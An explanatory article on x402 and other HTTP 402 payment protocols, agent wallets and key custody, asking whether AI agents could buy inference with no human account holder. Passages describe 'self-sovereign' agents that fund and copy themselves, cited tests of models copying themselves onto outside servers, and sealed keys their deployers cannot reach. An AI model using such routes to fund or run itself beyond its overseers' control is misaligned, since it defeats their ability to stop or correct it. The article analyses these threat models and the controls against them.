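# Cryptocurrency and machine-to-machine payments for buying AI inference

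## Why paying for AI inference has needed a person

Inference means running a trained AI model to get an output, such as an answer, a summary or a block of code. Few users own hardware that can run a large model, so most buy inference over the internet from a seller that runs or resells one. Since 2025, several payment protocols have let a program pay for a single model call by signing a cryptocurrency transfer, without anyone first registering with the seller. The designers had AI agents in mind as customers. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling other software, and it uses inference at every step. If an agent could earn money, hold it and spend it on more inference, it might keep running without anyone paying its bills or anyone a seller or court could hold accountable.

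### The account behind the API key

Sellers usually price inference by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. These tokens are unrelated to cryptocurrency tokens, which are units of value on a blockchain. Before making the first request, the customer opens an account, accepts the seller's terms and attaches a payment card, though a larger company may arrange to pay by invoice. The seller then issues an API key, a long secret string that the customer's program attaches to each request. The seller counts the tokens going in and out and charges the account linked to the key. The program can make requests with no person present, but someone must be responsible for the account. The seller bills that account holder, and can suspend them for breaking the terms or sue them over a debt.

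AI agents have depended on people to pay for inference. When Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, released its x402 payment protocol, Reppel, Dalal and Kim (2025) complained in *Introducing x402* that agents still relied on credit cards, prepaid API keys and subscriptions that humans had to manage. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) place such agents on the lowest of four levels of independence. A human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can stop the agent by ending its process or revoking its credentials.

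How much a seller's refusal matters depends partly on the model. Some developers keep a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) private, so buyers can get authorized access only from the developer or a firm it licenses. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can serve the model. Many sellers can therefore offer the same open-weight model, and a buyer refused by one can try another.

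### What a blockchain address changes

A program cannot open a bank account or take out a card in its own name. Marino and Juels (2025) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that conventional money generally has to pass through banks and similar institutions. Governments use these institutions to control payments. US know-your-customer rules, for instance, require financial institutions to identify their customers, and an agent has no natural-person identity to present. The law also does not treat an agent as a party that can owe money. Qu and colleagues note that liability typically falls on whoever developed, deployed or operated the software.

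Identity checks have also been an obstacle in practice. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Black and colleagues in which models managed many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside servers but struggled with identity verification in particular. Those tests date from 2025, so they are better evidence that identity verification is a barrier than of how much it hinders current models.

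A program cannot get an account in the conventional payment system without an owner, but a person or company can open the account and let the program spend from it. Marino and Juels point to products and projects of this kind from Stripe, Visa and Mastercard, and Allen and colleagues conclude that automated payment does not require a blockchain.

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement without a central operator. Any program can generate a private key, essentially a very large random number, and derive from it an address that can receive funds, without submitting an application or giving a name. Whoever holds the key can sign transfers out of that address, usually through software called a wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) says that in the standard arrangement, possession of the key "equals unilateral control". The paper considers this a poor fit for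 agents and recommends that owners instead delegate limited authority, with spending caps and a way to revoke it. Wallets differ widely in how many of these controls they offer.

A new address is empty, though. The program must earn money or receive it from someone, and the sender has often bought it at an on-ramp, a business that exchanges bank money for cryptocurrency and normally must identify its customers. An identified person therefore still tends to be involved where the money enters. Allen and colleagues trace this pattern in US regulation to 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency, which classed "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary "users".

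Using the currency best suited to pricing a model call also means relying on a company. Bitcoin and ether swing in price, which is awkward for a seller that charges a fraction of a cent per call. Allen and colleagues observe that payment protocols for agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and are mostly issued by companies. The most important one here is USDC, issued by Circle. Marino and Juels argue that nobody can generally freeze an account or halt a transfer on a blockchain. That is nearly true of bitcoin but, as they acknowledge, much less true of stablecoins, because Circle and its competitor Tether can freeze the tokens at an address.

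### From a reserved status code to a foundation

People have wanted to build payment into the web almost since it began. Browsers and servers exchange pages using a protocol called HTTP, in which the server answers each request with a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol* (Fielding, Gettys and colleagues, January 1997), the first standard for HTTP version 1.1, reserved code 402, "Payment Required", for future use. The code was meant for digital cash or micropayments, according to MDN's *402 Payment Required*, a reference page for web developers, but no common convention for using it followed. Two later revisions of the standard still did not define its use, as SuikaWiki's *402* documents.

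Accounts differ on why micropayments did not catch on. Reppel and colleagues blame cost. The company 21.co had earlier built micropayments on Bitcoin, but they relied on payment channels that were expensive to open and close. By 2025, fees on newer networks such as Coinbase's Base had fallen to about one cent. Allen and colleagues argue instead that people found it tiring to decide, page by page, whether something was worth a few cents, so shops bundled purchases and the rest of the web turned to advertising. Micropayments still did not catch on after cryptocurrencies lowered the cost of paying, which favours the second explanation. If it is right, the change that matters is that software agents can now do the buying, because an owner can set a spending policy once and an agent can apply it thousands of times.

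Some of the Bitcoin work produced a usable protocol, L402. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper, 2025) counts it among the earliest attempts to use code 402 with a blockchain. L402 relies on the Lightning Network, where two parties open a channel, exchange many payments off the main ledger, and record only the final balance on Bitcoin. It pairs these payments with a macaroon, a credential similar to a web cookie that carries its own conditions of use.

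Coinbase released x402 on 6 May 2025. The server answers a request with code 402 and a price, and the buyer resends the request with a signed stablecoin transfer attached. The signed payment authorizes the request, so x402 needs no macaroon. The seller chooses which token and blockchain to accept. Reppel and colleagues presented paying "per inference" as one of the first uses and listed Hyperbolic, which sells inference on rented graphics processors, among the early partners.

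Other schemes appeared over the same months, and not all of them compete with x402. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, covers authorization, meaning whether a purchase reflects what the agent's owner wanted and who is responsible if it doesn't. *Paying to Know* (2026) therefore combines the two, using x402 to price and settle a request and AP2 to tie it to the owner's budget. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, for purchases over its existing network. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, began testing a system that charges AI crawlers for access and bills each crawler's card or bank account once a day. In April 2026 the trade outlet PYMNTS described x402 as one layer among several and listed adoption, trust and economic viability as open problems.

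Cloudflare also proposed adding daily billing to x402. *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, by Allen, Whiteside and colleagues, describes a "deferred" scheme in which the buyer signs a promise to pay, the seller attributes it to the account associated with the signature, and the payment is settled later by card, bank or stablecoin. The scheme does not require a blockchain, and the buyer again needs an account, so an x402 payment in this form would be a conventional purchase except for the new handshake between buyer and seller.

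The same post announced a foundation to promote the protocol. *x402 foundation*, an entry in the cryptocurrency encyclopaedia IQ.wiki, dates the announcement to 23 September 2025. Governance then moved in stages, beginning on 2 April 2026, when the Linux Foundation (2026), the non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, announced that it was launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase's contribution of the protocol. Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation*, a page from that spring, described a "formation phase" in which the governing board had not yet taken its seats. The foundation formally started on 14 July 2026, when the Linux Foundation (2026) declared it operational and Coinbase's contribution complete.

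Forty organizations had joined the foundation by then, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe, Circle, and two sellers of inference, Google and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, although Coinbase had named Anthropic as a collaborator at the 2025 launch. Members are not required to sell model calls through x402. The foundation also covers payment methods ranging from stablecoins to ordinary cards, so the label "x402" alone doesn't show what kind of money was used or whether a bank customer was behind the payment.

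### Three claims that sound alike

In their launch post, Reppel and colleagues called x402 "economic autonomy for software". Phrases like this combine three claims that each need their own evidence.

The most modest claim is that the buyer has no account with the seller. The basic form of x402 is designed for this. Cloudflare's Allen and colleagues write that programs can transact "without the need for accounts, subscriptions, or API keys". A specification and one working service are enough to prove this claim.

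The claim that no human holds an account anywhere in the payment chain is a much larger one. Suppose a developer buys USDC on an exchange under her own name, moves it to a wallet and lets a script spend it on model calls. She has no account with the seller of inference, but the exchange knows who she is. Payment records cannot settle whether such a person exists. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that nothing on the blockchain marks who controls a payment, and that companies providing wallets for agents routinely fill many of them from a single treasury. Loose vocabulary adds to the problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, defines an autonomous financial agent as one that transacts without human approval for each payment, and counts custodial accounts and delegated payment credentials among its wallets, so an agent spending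 from its owner's card could qualify. To show that no account holder exists, an investigator would have to trace the money to its source and check every exchange, wallet company and host along the way for a customer's name.

Having money does not by itself make software impossible for humans to stop. In their survey, Allen and colleagues distinguish intelligence autonomy, the capacity to act on one's own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, which is resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides neither. It allows automation, so an agent can pay without waiting for approval, but its operator can still switch off the server. Qu and colleagues likewise find that an agent that covers its own costs stops if its machine is shut down or its hosting account is closed, whatever its balance.

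Developers who want to remove that control have to change where the agent runs and who can access its key. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes "sovereign" agents that generate their keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor, so that even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract the keys or sign in its place. A human principal still holds the owner keys, sets the objective and collects the surplus, and sealing the agent's keys does not keep the machine running.

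### Four conditions for software that pays its own way

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that earns, holds and spends enough to keep itself running without a human sponsor. Their full definition also requires that it can move or copy itself to new hosts and adapt its methods. To buy inference with no human account holder, such a system would have to meet four conditions at once.

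An agent must control its funds. Holding an address is not enough if a company co-signs every transfer or the developer can empty the wallet. Qu and colleagues note that a developer who shares the agent's wallet can halt the agent by withdrawing the money. They expect this arrangement to be among the first to appear because it pays the developer.

A seller must accept those funds for a model good enough to do the agent's work. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter and AI/ML API as services that take cryptocurrency for model calls. Taking cryptocurrency does not by itself meet this condition, because a seller can still require an account to credit it to.

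Its income must cover its costs. Qu and colleagues write the break-even point as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

where the left side is expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and the right side adds up the costs of inference, outside tools, server rental and storage, transaction fees, and work that the agent has to repeat after failures. They cite one model, MiniMax M2.5, with a reported running cost of about one dollar an hour in some configurations. An agent running without a break at that rate would need about $168 a week to meet this one cost. An agent living on a starting balance from its creator has not met the condition, however long the balance lasts. Qu and colleagues add that profit need not be continuous or general: a narrow line of work that pays intermittently could be enough.

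Finally, nobody on the payment path must block the payment. An on-ramp can turn a customer away, a wallet company can decline to sign, and the service that submits an x402 payment to the blockchain can decline to submit it. Circle can freeze the USDC, and the seller can refuse the request. Any one of these can block a purchase, although the agent may be able to use a different seller or currency. An agent that met all four conditions would be paying for its own inference, but whoever ran its server could still turn it off.

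## How an HTTP 402 payment for a model call works

An x402 purchase involves the buyer's program, the seller's server and usually a facilitator, a service that checks the payment for the seller, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee. *x402 Specification v2* defines the messages the three exchange.

x402's *Seamless AI Payments, One Line of Code*, a promotional sheet, advertises the protocol as working "without pre-funded accounts". That is true of accounts with the seller, but the wallet must still contain stablecoins before the first call, so the buyer still pays in advance, only into a different place.

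### From request to response

A program that needs an answer from a language model sends its prompt to the seller's web address, much as a customer with an API key would, but without the key. A program without an address can query a directory called the "Bazaar", which lists services with their prices and accepted currencies.

The seller's server replies with status code 402 and a list of ways to pay. Each entry gives the payment scheme, the blockchain, the amount, the token, the address to pay and the number of seconds allowed for payment. Amounts are in the token's smallest unit. USDC has six decimal places, according to developer documentation from its issuer, Circle, so its smallest unit is a millionth of a dollar. The specification's sample price of 10,000 units is therefore one cent. A seller can list several combinations of token and blockchain, and the buyer's program picks one that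 its wallet can pay. An entry can also give an ordinary currency code and a bank network instead of a token and a blockchain.

The buyer's program then signs a transfer and sends the request again. According to the documentation for Base, Coinbase's blockchain network, this step needs no human approval. Budgets are outside the specification's scope, so any spending limit has to come from the wallet or the program. In the software kit for agents that Cloudflare's Allen and colleagues describe, the payment function can require a person's confirmation, and the developer turns this off to let the agent pay automatically.

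The messages travel in HTTP headers, which are labelled lines sent with a web request or reply. Version 2 of the protocol, which a post on the programmers' site DEV Community dates to 11 December 2025, puts the price in `PAYMENT-REQUIRED`, the signed payment in `PAYMENT-SIGNATURE` and the result in `PAYMENT-RESPONSE`. Verges's *Support for x402 protocol v2* lists the older names, `X-PAYMENT` and `X-PAYMENT-RESPONSE`, which still appear in software and research papers. Version 1 sent the price in the body of the reply.

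Before running the model, the server forwards the signed payment and its terms to the facilitator. The facilitator confirms that the signature belongs to the paying address, that the address has enough tokens, that the amount covers the price, and that the authorization is within its time limits and matches the seller's terms. It also simulates the transfer to check whether the blockchain would accept it. The facilitator then reports the payment as valid or gives a reason for rejecting it, such as `insufficient_funds`.

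None of this moves or reserves any money. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the check with a card authorization, in which the card issuer places a hold on the customer's credit and so guarantees the merchant payment for a period. An x402 check gives no such guarantee, because the buyer could spend the same balance elsewhere before the seller collects.

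In Coinbase's *How x402 works*, the server next runs the model, then has the facilitator settle the payment, and finally returns the answer. The seller therefore risks the cost of one model call if settlement fails, and the buyer pays after the model has run but before seeing the answer. Wang and colleagues note that a server may instead return the answer after the payment check, without waiting for settlement.

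To settle the payment, the facilitator submits the buyer's authorization to the token's contract, the program on the blockchain that keeps the token's balances. The contract moves the USDC from the buyer's address to the seller's, so the facilitator never holds it. Coinbase notes that because the facilitator pays the network fee, neither side needs the blockchain's native currency, which on Base is ether. The buyer needs only a key and some USDC. The server then returns the model's answer with the transaction's identifier. According to Base's documentation, the whole exchange takes a few seconds.

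The buyer has no equivalent of a card chargeback after settlement. Wang and colleagues describe the payment as effectively irreversible, so a buyer who receives a useless answer gets the money back only if the seller chooses to send a new transfer.

A seller can do the facilitator's work itself, but it must then check signatures, interact with a blockchain and keep funds available for fees. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* describes a hosted service that does all of this and also declines payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses. The seller connects to the service with an API key from its Coinbase account, while the buyer needs no account. Circle, which issues USDC, also runs two facilitators, so it can check and submit payments too.

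### What the buyer signs

On Base and other networks that run programs in Ethereum's format, x402's basic payment uses a transfer method that Kim, Britz and Knott (2020) proposed for token contracts in *ERC-3009*. The x402 documents call this method EIP-3009. It lets a token holder authorize a transfer by signing six fields, while somebody else submits it and pays the fee.

| Field | What it contains |
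|---|---|
| `from` | The buyer's blockchain address |
| `to` | The seller's blockchain address |
| `value` | The amount, in the token's base units |
| `validAfter` | The time after which the transfer becomes valid |
| `validBefore` | The time at which the authorization expires |
| `nonce` | A random 32-byte number that the contract accepts only once |

None of the six signed fields names a person, a company or an account. The two addresses are strings that any program can generate for itself, and the other four fields are numbers. The unsigned part of the message adds the service's URL and a copy of the seller's terms, and the core format has no field for a name there either.

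The payment doesn't include the buyer's name, but a public ledger shows the `from` address with every other payment made from it. The seller also receives the prompt and the network address from which the request came. Sellers can require more than the six fields, because the specification lets them combine payment with an authentication system, for instance to give verified users a lower price.

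The wallet does not sign the fields directly. It first runs them through a hash function $H$, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint:

$$d = H\big(\texttt{0x1901} \,\Vert\, D \,\Vert\, H(T, \textit{from}, \textit{to}, \textit{value}, \textit{validAfter}, \textit{validBefore}, \textit{nonce})\big)$$

Here $\Vert$ joins pieces of data end to end, $\texttt{0x1901}$ is a fixed prefix, and $T$ marks the message as a transfer authorization. $D$ is also a fingerprint, usually of the token contract's name, version, address and blockchain. The wallet signs $d$ with the private key. Including $D$ ties the signature to one contract on one network, so nobody can use a signature for USDC on Base to move USDC on another network.

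The token contract repeats the calculation and uses the signature to work out which address signed. It makes the transfer only if that address matches `from`, the time falls within the limits and the nonce is new. It then marks the nonce as used. If a facilitator redirected the payment or raised the amount, the fingerprint would change and the contract would reject the signature. The buyer therefore doesn't have to trust the facilitator with the money, though both sides depend on it to submit the payment.

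When transactions have to execute in numerical order, one stuck transaction holds up the rest. Kim and colleagues chose random nonces so that a holder can have many authorizations outstanding at once, which suits an agent making several model calls in parallel. The time limits protect the holder from a transfer that goes through long after the purchase, and in the specification's sample payment they are only 65 seconds apart. The standard also includes an optional function that lets the buyer cancel an authorization before settlement.

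Anyone who obtains the buyer's signature can submit it before it expires, but the tokens still go to the address that the buyer signed. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EIP-3009 also has a stricter version, in which only the payee can submit the signature, but x402 requires the version that lets anyone submit it. The signature therefore doesn't bind the seller to a particular facilitator, and a facilitator's refusal doesn't by itself stop the transfer.

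Ling, Chen and colleagues explain that the signature fixes the payee, amount, nonce and expiry but not the service, so the seller's own software has to match each payment to the right request. This also limits what an investigator can learn from the blockchain, because the transfer itself shows one address paying another a fraction of a cent, whether for a model's answer or a weather forecast.

On Solana, another network that x402 supports, the buyer prepares a complete transaction instead of authorizing a contract to make a transfer. Wang and colleagues show that the transaction lists the token, the buyer's and seller's token accounts, the owner's key and the amount. It carries the identifier of a recent block instead of `validAfter`, `validBefore` and a random nonce, and the network rejects the transaction once that block is too old. The buyer signs as owner of the tokens, and the facilitator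 signs as fee payer.

On Solana, the facilitator signs a transaction that the buyer wrote, so the specification limits the transaction to two instructions that set the computing fee and one that makes the transfer. The facilitator's address must not appear in any of these instructions, which stops the buyer from adding a payment from the facilitator's funds. The amount must equal the price exactly, whereas on Base it may be higher. Solana payments can use any token on the network, while EIP-3009 works only for tokens whose contracts implement it, such as USDC. Neither form of payment includes a person's name.

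### Paying for an answer of unknown length

An inference seller that charges by the token cannot know the price of a call in advance, because it cannot tell how long the answer will be. Suppose it charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. These prices are only illustrative. Since a USDC base unit is a millionth of a dollar, they amount to 0.5 and 1.5 base units per token, and a call costs

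$$c = 0.5\,n_{\text{in}} + 1.5\,n_{\text{out}}$$

base units, where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and a cap of 2,000 tokens on the answer, the call can cost at most 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,000 units, or $0.004. If the model stops after 500 tokens, the cost is 1,000 + 750 = 1,750 units, or $0.00175.

Under x402's original scheme, `exact`, the buyer authorizes one amount and the seller collects all of it. The seller can't adjust the amount later because `value` is one of the fields the buyer signs under EIP-3009. If the seller quoted 4,000 units, the buyer of the 500-token answer would pay 4,000 units for an answer that costs 1,750. If the seller instead charged a flat 2,500 units per call, it would break even on 1,000-token answers and lose money on longer ones, and buyers who need long answers would have the most reason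 to choose that seller.

Coinbase announced `upto`, a scheme for this problem, on 9 April 2026. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, the announcement listed inference among the services the scheme would make possible. Documentation from Polygon, a blockchain network, describes the steps for a model call. The 402 reply states a maximum charge, the buyer authorizes it, the server runs the model and measures usage, and the facilitator settles the actual amount. In the documentation's example, the buyer authorizes 4,000 units and the seller collects 1,750, so the other 2,250 stay in the buyer's wallet.

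This scheme needs a different contract, Permit2, which moves tokens with the holder's signed permission and can take less than the signed amount. The holder must first approve Permit2 as a spender. This approval normally requires a transaction with its own fee, but Coinbase's facilitator covers the fee for tokens that support an additional standard, so the buyer still doesn't need ether. The signed permission again consists of addresses, amounts, time limits and a nonce. According to an article on DEV Community, each signature allows one settlement. If the final charge is zero, nothing goes onto the blockchain.

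The buyer still relies on the seller to count tokens honestly. Fireblocks, a company that sells digital-asset software to businesses, warns developers that there is "no protocol-level cap below the signed maximum". A seller could charge 4,000 units for the 500-token answer and the blockchain would accept it. The buyer can count the tokens in the visible answer, but not the hidden reasoning tokens that some models generate and sellers bill for. Base advises sellers to decide what they will charge for failures, timeouts and partial work before they open a service. The signed maximum is the buyer's firm protection, so it is worth setting a tight cap on the length of the answer.

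The ceiling also affects how much the buyer needs to hold. A wallet with 3,000 units could pay for the 500-token answer, but it could not cover the 4,000-unit ceiling that the facilitator checks beforehand. The gap between the ceiling and the final charge can be much wider. In a tutorial from the blockchain network Avalanche, users of a chat service authorize $0.50 per message and typically pay much less. The buyer needs no account, but the service gets its answers from OpenRouter, where its operator presumably has one.

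Facilitator fees are a further problem for calls this cheap. Coinbase charges a seller $0.001 for each blockchain transaction after the first 1,000 in a month, and both `exact` and `upto` use one transaction per purchase. On the $0.00175 call, the fee would take 57% of the seller's revenue, before the cost of running the model. With Coinbase's `batch-settlement` scheme, the buyer deposits money for the seller in advance and signs a voucher for each call, and the facilitator later collects on many vouchers in a single transaction. Spread over 1,000 calls, the fee falls to one base unit per call. The deposit brings back something close to prepaid credit, though without a named account. Coinbase's facilitator offers both `upto` and `batch-settlement` on Ethereum-type networks, but only `exact` on Solana.

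### Other payment protocols that use code 402

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Google's AP2 mainly address whether an agent has authority to buy, rather than how it pays.

| Protocol | What the buyer must hold | Who stands between buyer and seller | Is an account needed? | Can the buyer reverse a payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402 with `exact` or `upto` | A key and stablecoins | A facilitator, unless the seller does its work, and the stablecoin's issuer | Not with the seller | Not after settlement |
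| Machine Payments Protocol | A card, bitcoin on Lightning, or stablecoins | Stripe, the card network and a bank for cards; varies for other methods | Not with the seller for payment, but a card has an account behind it | Cards allow disputes; Lightning and stablecoin payments do not |
| L402 | Bitcoin on the Lightning Network | Operators of Lightning nodes, and the wallet company if there is one | Not with the seller | No |
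| Cloudflare's deferred scheme | A published signing key and a way to pay the later bill | The network that handles billing | Yes | The delay leaves time for disputes |

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) was developed by the payment company Stripe and Tempo Labs, which develops a blockchain for payments. *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Ryan, Moxey and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of the protocol in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that maintains the HTTP standard. The draft dates from September 2026, expires in March 2027 and is still a work in progress. The exchange follows the same pattern as in x402 but uses HTTP's existing authentication headers. The server sends the price in `WWW-Authenticate`, and the client normally returns the payment in `Authorization`.

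MPP leaves the transfer of money to a separate specification for each payment method. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* lists cards through Stripe, Bitcoin's Lightning Network and stablecoins, and adds that MPP buyers can also use existing x402 services. MPP also has "sessions" for pay-as-you-go services, with costs below a cent. A seller can include a fingerprint of the request's contents in the MPP price quote to tie the payment to one prompt, which x402's signature does not do.

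The draft looks stricter than x402 on accounts, though its rule covers only payment. Ryan and colleagues write that servers "MUST NOT require user accounts for payment", but they also describe services that require both a login and a payment, and advise the seller to check the login before quoting a price. Card payments can comply with the rule even though a bank knows the cardholder's name. The draft also provides a reply for cases where the payment succeeds but the seller refuses the buyer as a matter of policy, but it sets no refund procedure. It advises buyers' software, especially wallets in web browsers, to ask for explicit confirmation before authorizing a payment. This advice is not binding, and an agent that pays on its own would have to ignore it.

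L402 needs no facilitator. The 402 reply contains a Lightning invoice and a macaroon, the credential that carries its own conditions of use. When the buyer's program pays the invoice, it receives a secret number $s$ as proof of payment, and it sends $s$ back with the macaroon. The server checks that

$$H(s) = h$$

where $h$ is a fingerprint that the macaroon and the invoice share. This takes one calculation and no search through payment records. The buyer can present the same macaroon again for as long as its conditions allow, so one payment can cover several calls. The payment itself passes through nodes whose operators forward it for a small fee. They cannot keep it, because each of them collects only by passing the secret on.

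A buyer can run its own Lightning node and fund a channel with a transaction on the Bitcoin blockchain, or it can use a company's wallet, though the company may require an account even though the seller does not. The seller must convert its dollar price into bitcoin at the current rate. As with `exact`, a fixed-sum invoice makes it hard to price answers of unknown length.

Cloudflare's deferred scheme, proposed by Allen and colleagues, relies least on cryptocurrency. The buyer signs the web request itself with a private key, and the matching public key is listed in a hosted directory. The signature shows which registered agent promised to pay, but not whether it has any money. The seller delivers at once and can combine a day's purchases into one bill, so 1,000 of the 500-token calls would become a single charge of $1.75. Allen and colleagues chose delayed settlement partly to allow for disputes,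 which x402's basic form does not. But a seller that delivers before it is sure of payment is extending credit. If the bill goes unpaid, it needs someone to pursue, who would be hard to find if the buyer were software with no responsible owner.

Specifications like these describe what a seller can do, but they don't show whether any seller offers a capable model to buyers without accounts, or whether anyone buys inference this way. Their formal status is also a poor guide to whether they are used. EIP-3009 is still a draft six years after Kim and colleagues proposed it, yet x402's payments on Base depend on it.

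## Agent wallets and who controls the keys

A token contract can confirm that a signature matches the paying address, but it can't identify who or what prompted the wallet to sign. The agent may hold the key itself, or it may have asked a company to sign within limits a person set. The seller receives the same six signed fields in both cases.

### From bank cards to bare keys

Several parties can share control of a wallet. One party may be able to sign payments while another sets the spending limit or can cut the agent off. The table lists wallet designs by how much control a company has, from most to none.

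| Design | Who can sign or approve a payment | Who sets limits | Who can revoke the agent's access | How the owner recovers from lost credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated card or bank credential | The bank or card issuer | The customer, the bank and the card network | Any of the three | The bank issues a new credential, and the money stays in the account |
| Custodial wallet | The wallet company | The company and its customer | Either of them | The company restores access after checking who the customer is |
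| Split key or secure hardware | Enough holders of key shares, or the code inside the hardware | Holders whose share is needed, or whoever controls the code | The same parties | The remaining shares may be enough; sealed hardware needs a backup |
| Smart-contract wallet | The owner's key, or a session key within its limits | The owner | The owner | Backup keys or trusted contacts, if the owner named them in advance |
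| Self-custody | Anyone with a copy of the key | Whoever controls the software that uses the key | Nobody, though a holder can move the funds to a new address | A backup of the key, or nothing |

With a delegated card, the agent holds no money. The card network replaces the card number with a token that works only for that agent, and sometimes only up to a set amount. The bank still approves or declines each payment, and the cardholder can dispute a charge. But cards work poorly for small purchases. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a developer guide from the preview period, argues that minimum card fees make payments of a few cents uneconomic.

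A custodial wallet works much like a bank account. A company holds the keys, and when the agent sends a payment instruction, the company decides whether to sign it. If the company fails or closes the account, the customer may have to wait for the money or lose it.

Splitting the key means that no one party needs to hold all of it. In a simple two-of-three scheme, software hides the key $k$ in a straight line:

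$$f(x) = k + ax \pmod q$$

Here $a$ is a random number and $q$ is a large prime. The owner receives the point $f(1)$, the agent $f(2)$ and the wallet company $f(3)$. Nobody can learn anything about $k$ from one point, but any two determine the line. For example, the owner and the agent could calculate $k = 2f(1) - f(2) \pmod q$. More advanced schemes produce a signature from the shares without reassembling the key.

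In this example, the agent can pay with help from either the owner or the company, so the company cannot block a payment that the owner supports. The owner and the company can also act together to move the money away from a misbehaving agent. If the agent could sign only with the company, the company could veto its payments. Control of a split-key wallet therefore depends on which combinations of shares can sign.

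With secure hardware, code running in a sealed part of the processor determines when the wallet signs a transaction. Whoever can change that code therefore controls the wallet. If nobody can change it, the developer cannot take the money back, but also cannot fix a mistake.

A smart-contract wallet is a program on the blockchain that holds funds and applies its owner's rules. The owner can give the agent a session key, a second key with limited powers, such as sending up to $5 a day to approved addresses for a month. The contract rejects any transaction outside those limits, and no company has to be involved. Allen and colleagues describe caps and rate limits as controls that work before harm occurs. They also suggest circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when it suddenly spends much faster than usual, much as stock exchanges halt trading.

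These limits are hard to apply to x402's basic payment. A contract has no private key, so it cannot produce an ordinary signature. Current versions of USDC can call a wallet contract to check whether a signature is valid, but the contract cannot update a running total during that check. An owner who wants a firm daily cap can have the contract release an allowance to an ordinary address for the agent to spend.

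With an ordinary address in self-custody, the agent's program reads a key from storage and signs transactions with it. Any spending limit is part of the same software, so a person or the agent itself can change it. No company can veto a payment, but a person may still have control. A developer who created the key may have kept a copy, and the blockchain cannot show whether one exists.

### Amazon's managed wallet

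AgentCore is the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for building and running agents. AWS previewed payments in AgentCore in May 2026 and made them generally available in August. AWS's release notice, *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), lists support for the Machine Payments Protocol and for x402's `upto` scheme, which charges for a model call by actual use.

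The developer first connects the agent to a wallet provider, either Coinbase or Stripe-owned Privy. The developer's software then creates a wallet for the end user, the person whose money the agent will spend. AWS's *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions* explains that the user must add USDC, by buying it with a card or bank transfer or sending it from another wallet, and separately give the agent permission to sign. Payments fail until the user completes both steps.

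A permission given through Coinbase lasts 7, 30, 60 or 90 days, with 30 as the default, while one given through Privy lasts until the user revokes it. The agent has no access to the funding process, according to HKU SPACE's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a post on the website of a Hong Kong college.

The developer sets a further limit by opening a payment session with a maximum amount and an expiry time. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* explains that the service checks each payment against the session's budget before asking the provider to sign, and rejects any that would exceed it. This check runs outside the language model, so an agent that misreads a web page or follows a malicious instruction still cannot exceed the budget. The agent also never sees the developer's wallet credentials.

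*AI Agents Can Now Pay In USDC On AWS*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Yellow, gives an example of a $1 spending cap that expires after five minutes. At $0.004 a call, that would buy 250 model calls. The cap applies to one session, so total spending depends on who can open new sessions. HKU SPACE's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes how one AWS customer, t54, divides such permissions among four roles. Its running agent can pay but cannot raise its own limit or create a wallet.

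Sanctions screening depends on the provider and on the route a payment takes. According to the Yellow article, Coinbase's facilitator checks each transaction for links to sanctions and illicit finance. But in x402 the seller chooses the facilitator, so this check presumably doesn't cover payments that go through a different one. With Privy, the developer has to set up the screening. Privy's documentation recommends a denylist, updated at least daily from an approved source such as the US Treasury's sanctions list. Privy enforces the list only on wallets to which the developer has attached the denylist policy.

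The agent doesn't have self-custody of these wallets, despite how the companies describe them. In a marketplace listing, AWS calls Coinbase's product "Non-Custodial User Wallets", and AWS says it has neither custody nor control of the wallets, funds or keys. Yet AWS's software blocks payments over the cap, and the agent can no longer sign through Coinbase once the user's permission lapses. Privy applies the wallet's policies before signing. The user can revoke access under either provider.

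The developer still needs an AWS account, and AWS also bills the use of Coinbase wallets to that account. AWS names SpreadX as a customer that buys inference this way through BlockRun, a service that routes model calls and takes payment for each one over x402. SpreadX's agents may not need accounts with the companies that make the models, but SpreadX is responsible to AWS for what its agents do.

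### Proof that a person approved the purchase

A managed wallet enforces the limits of what a user has permitted, but the seller sees only the resulting payment. Google's AP2 and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol give the seller evidence of who is behind the payment.

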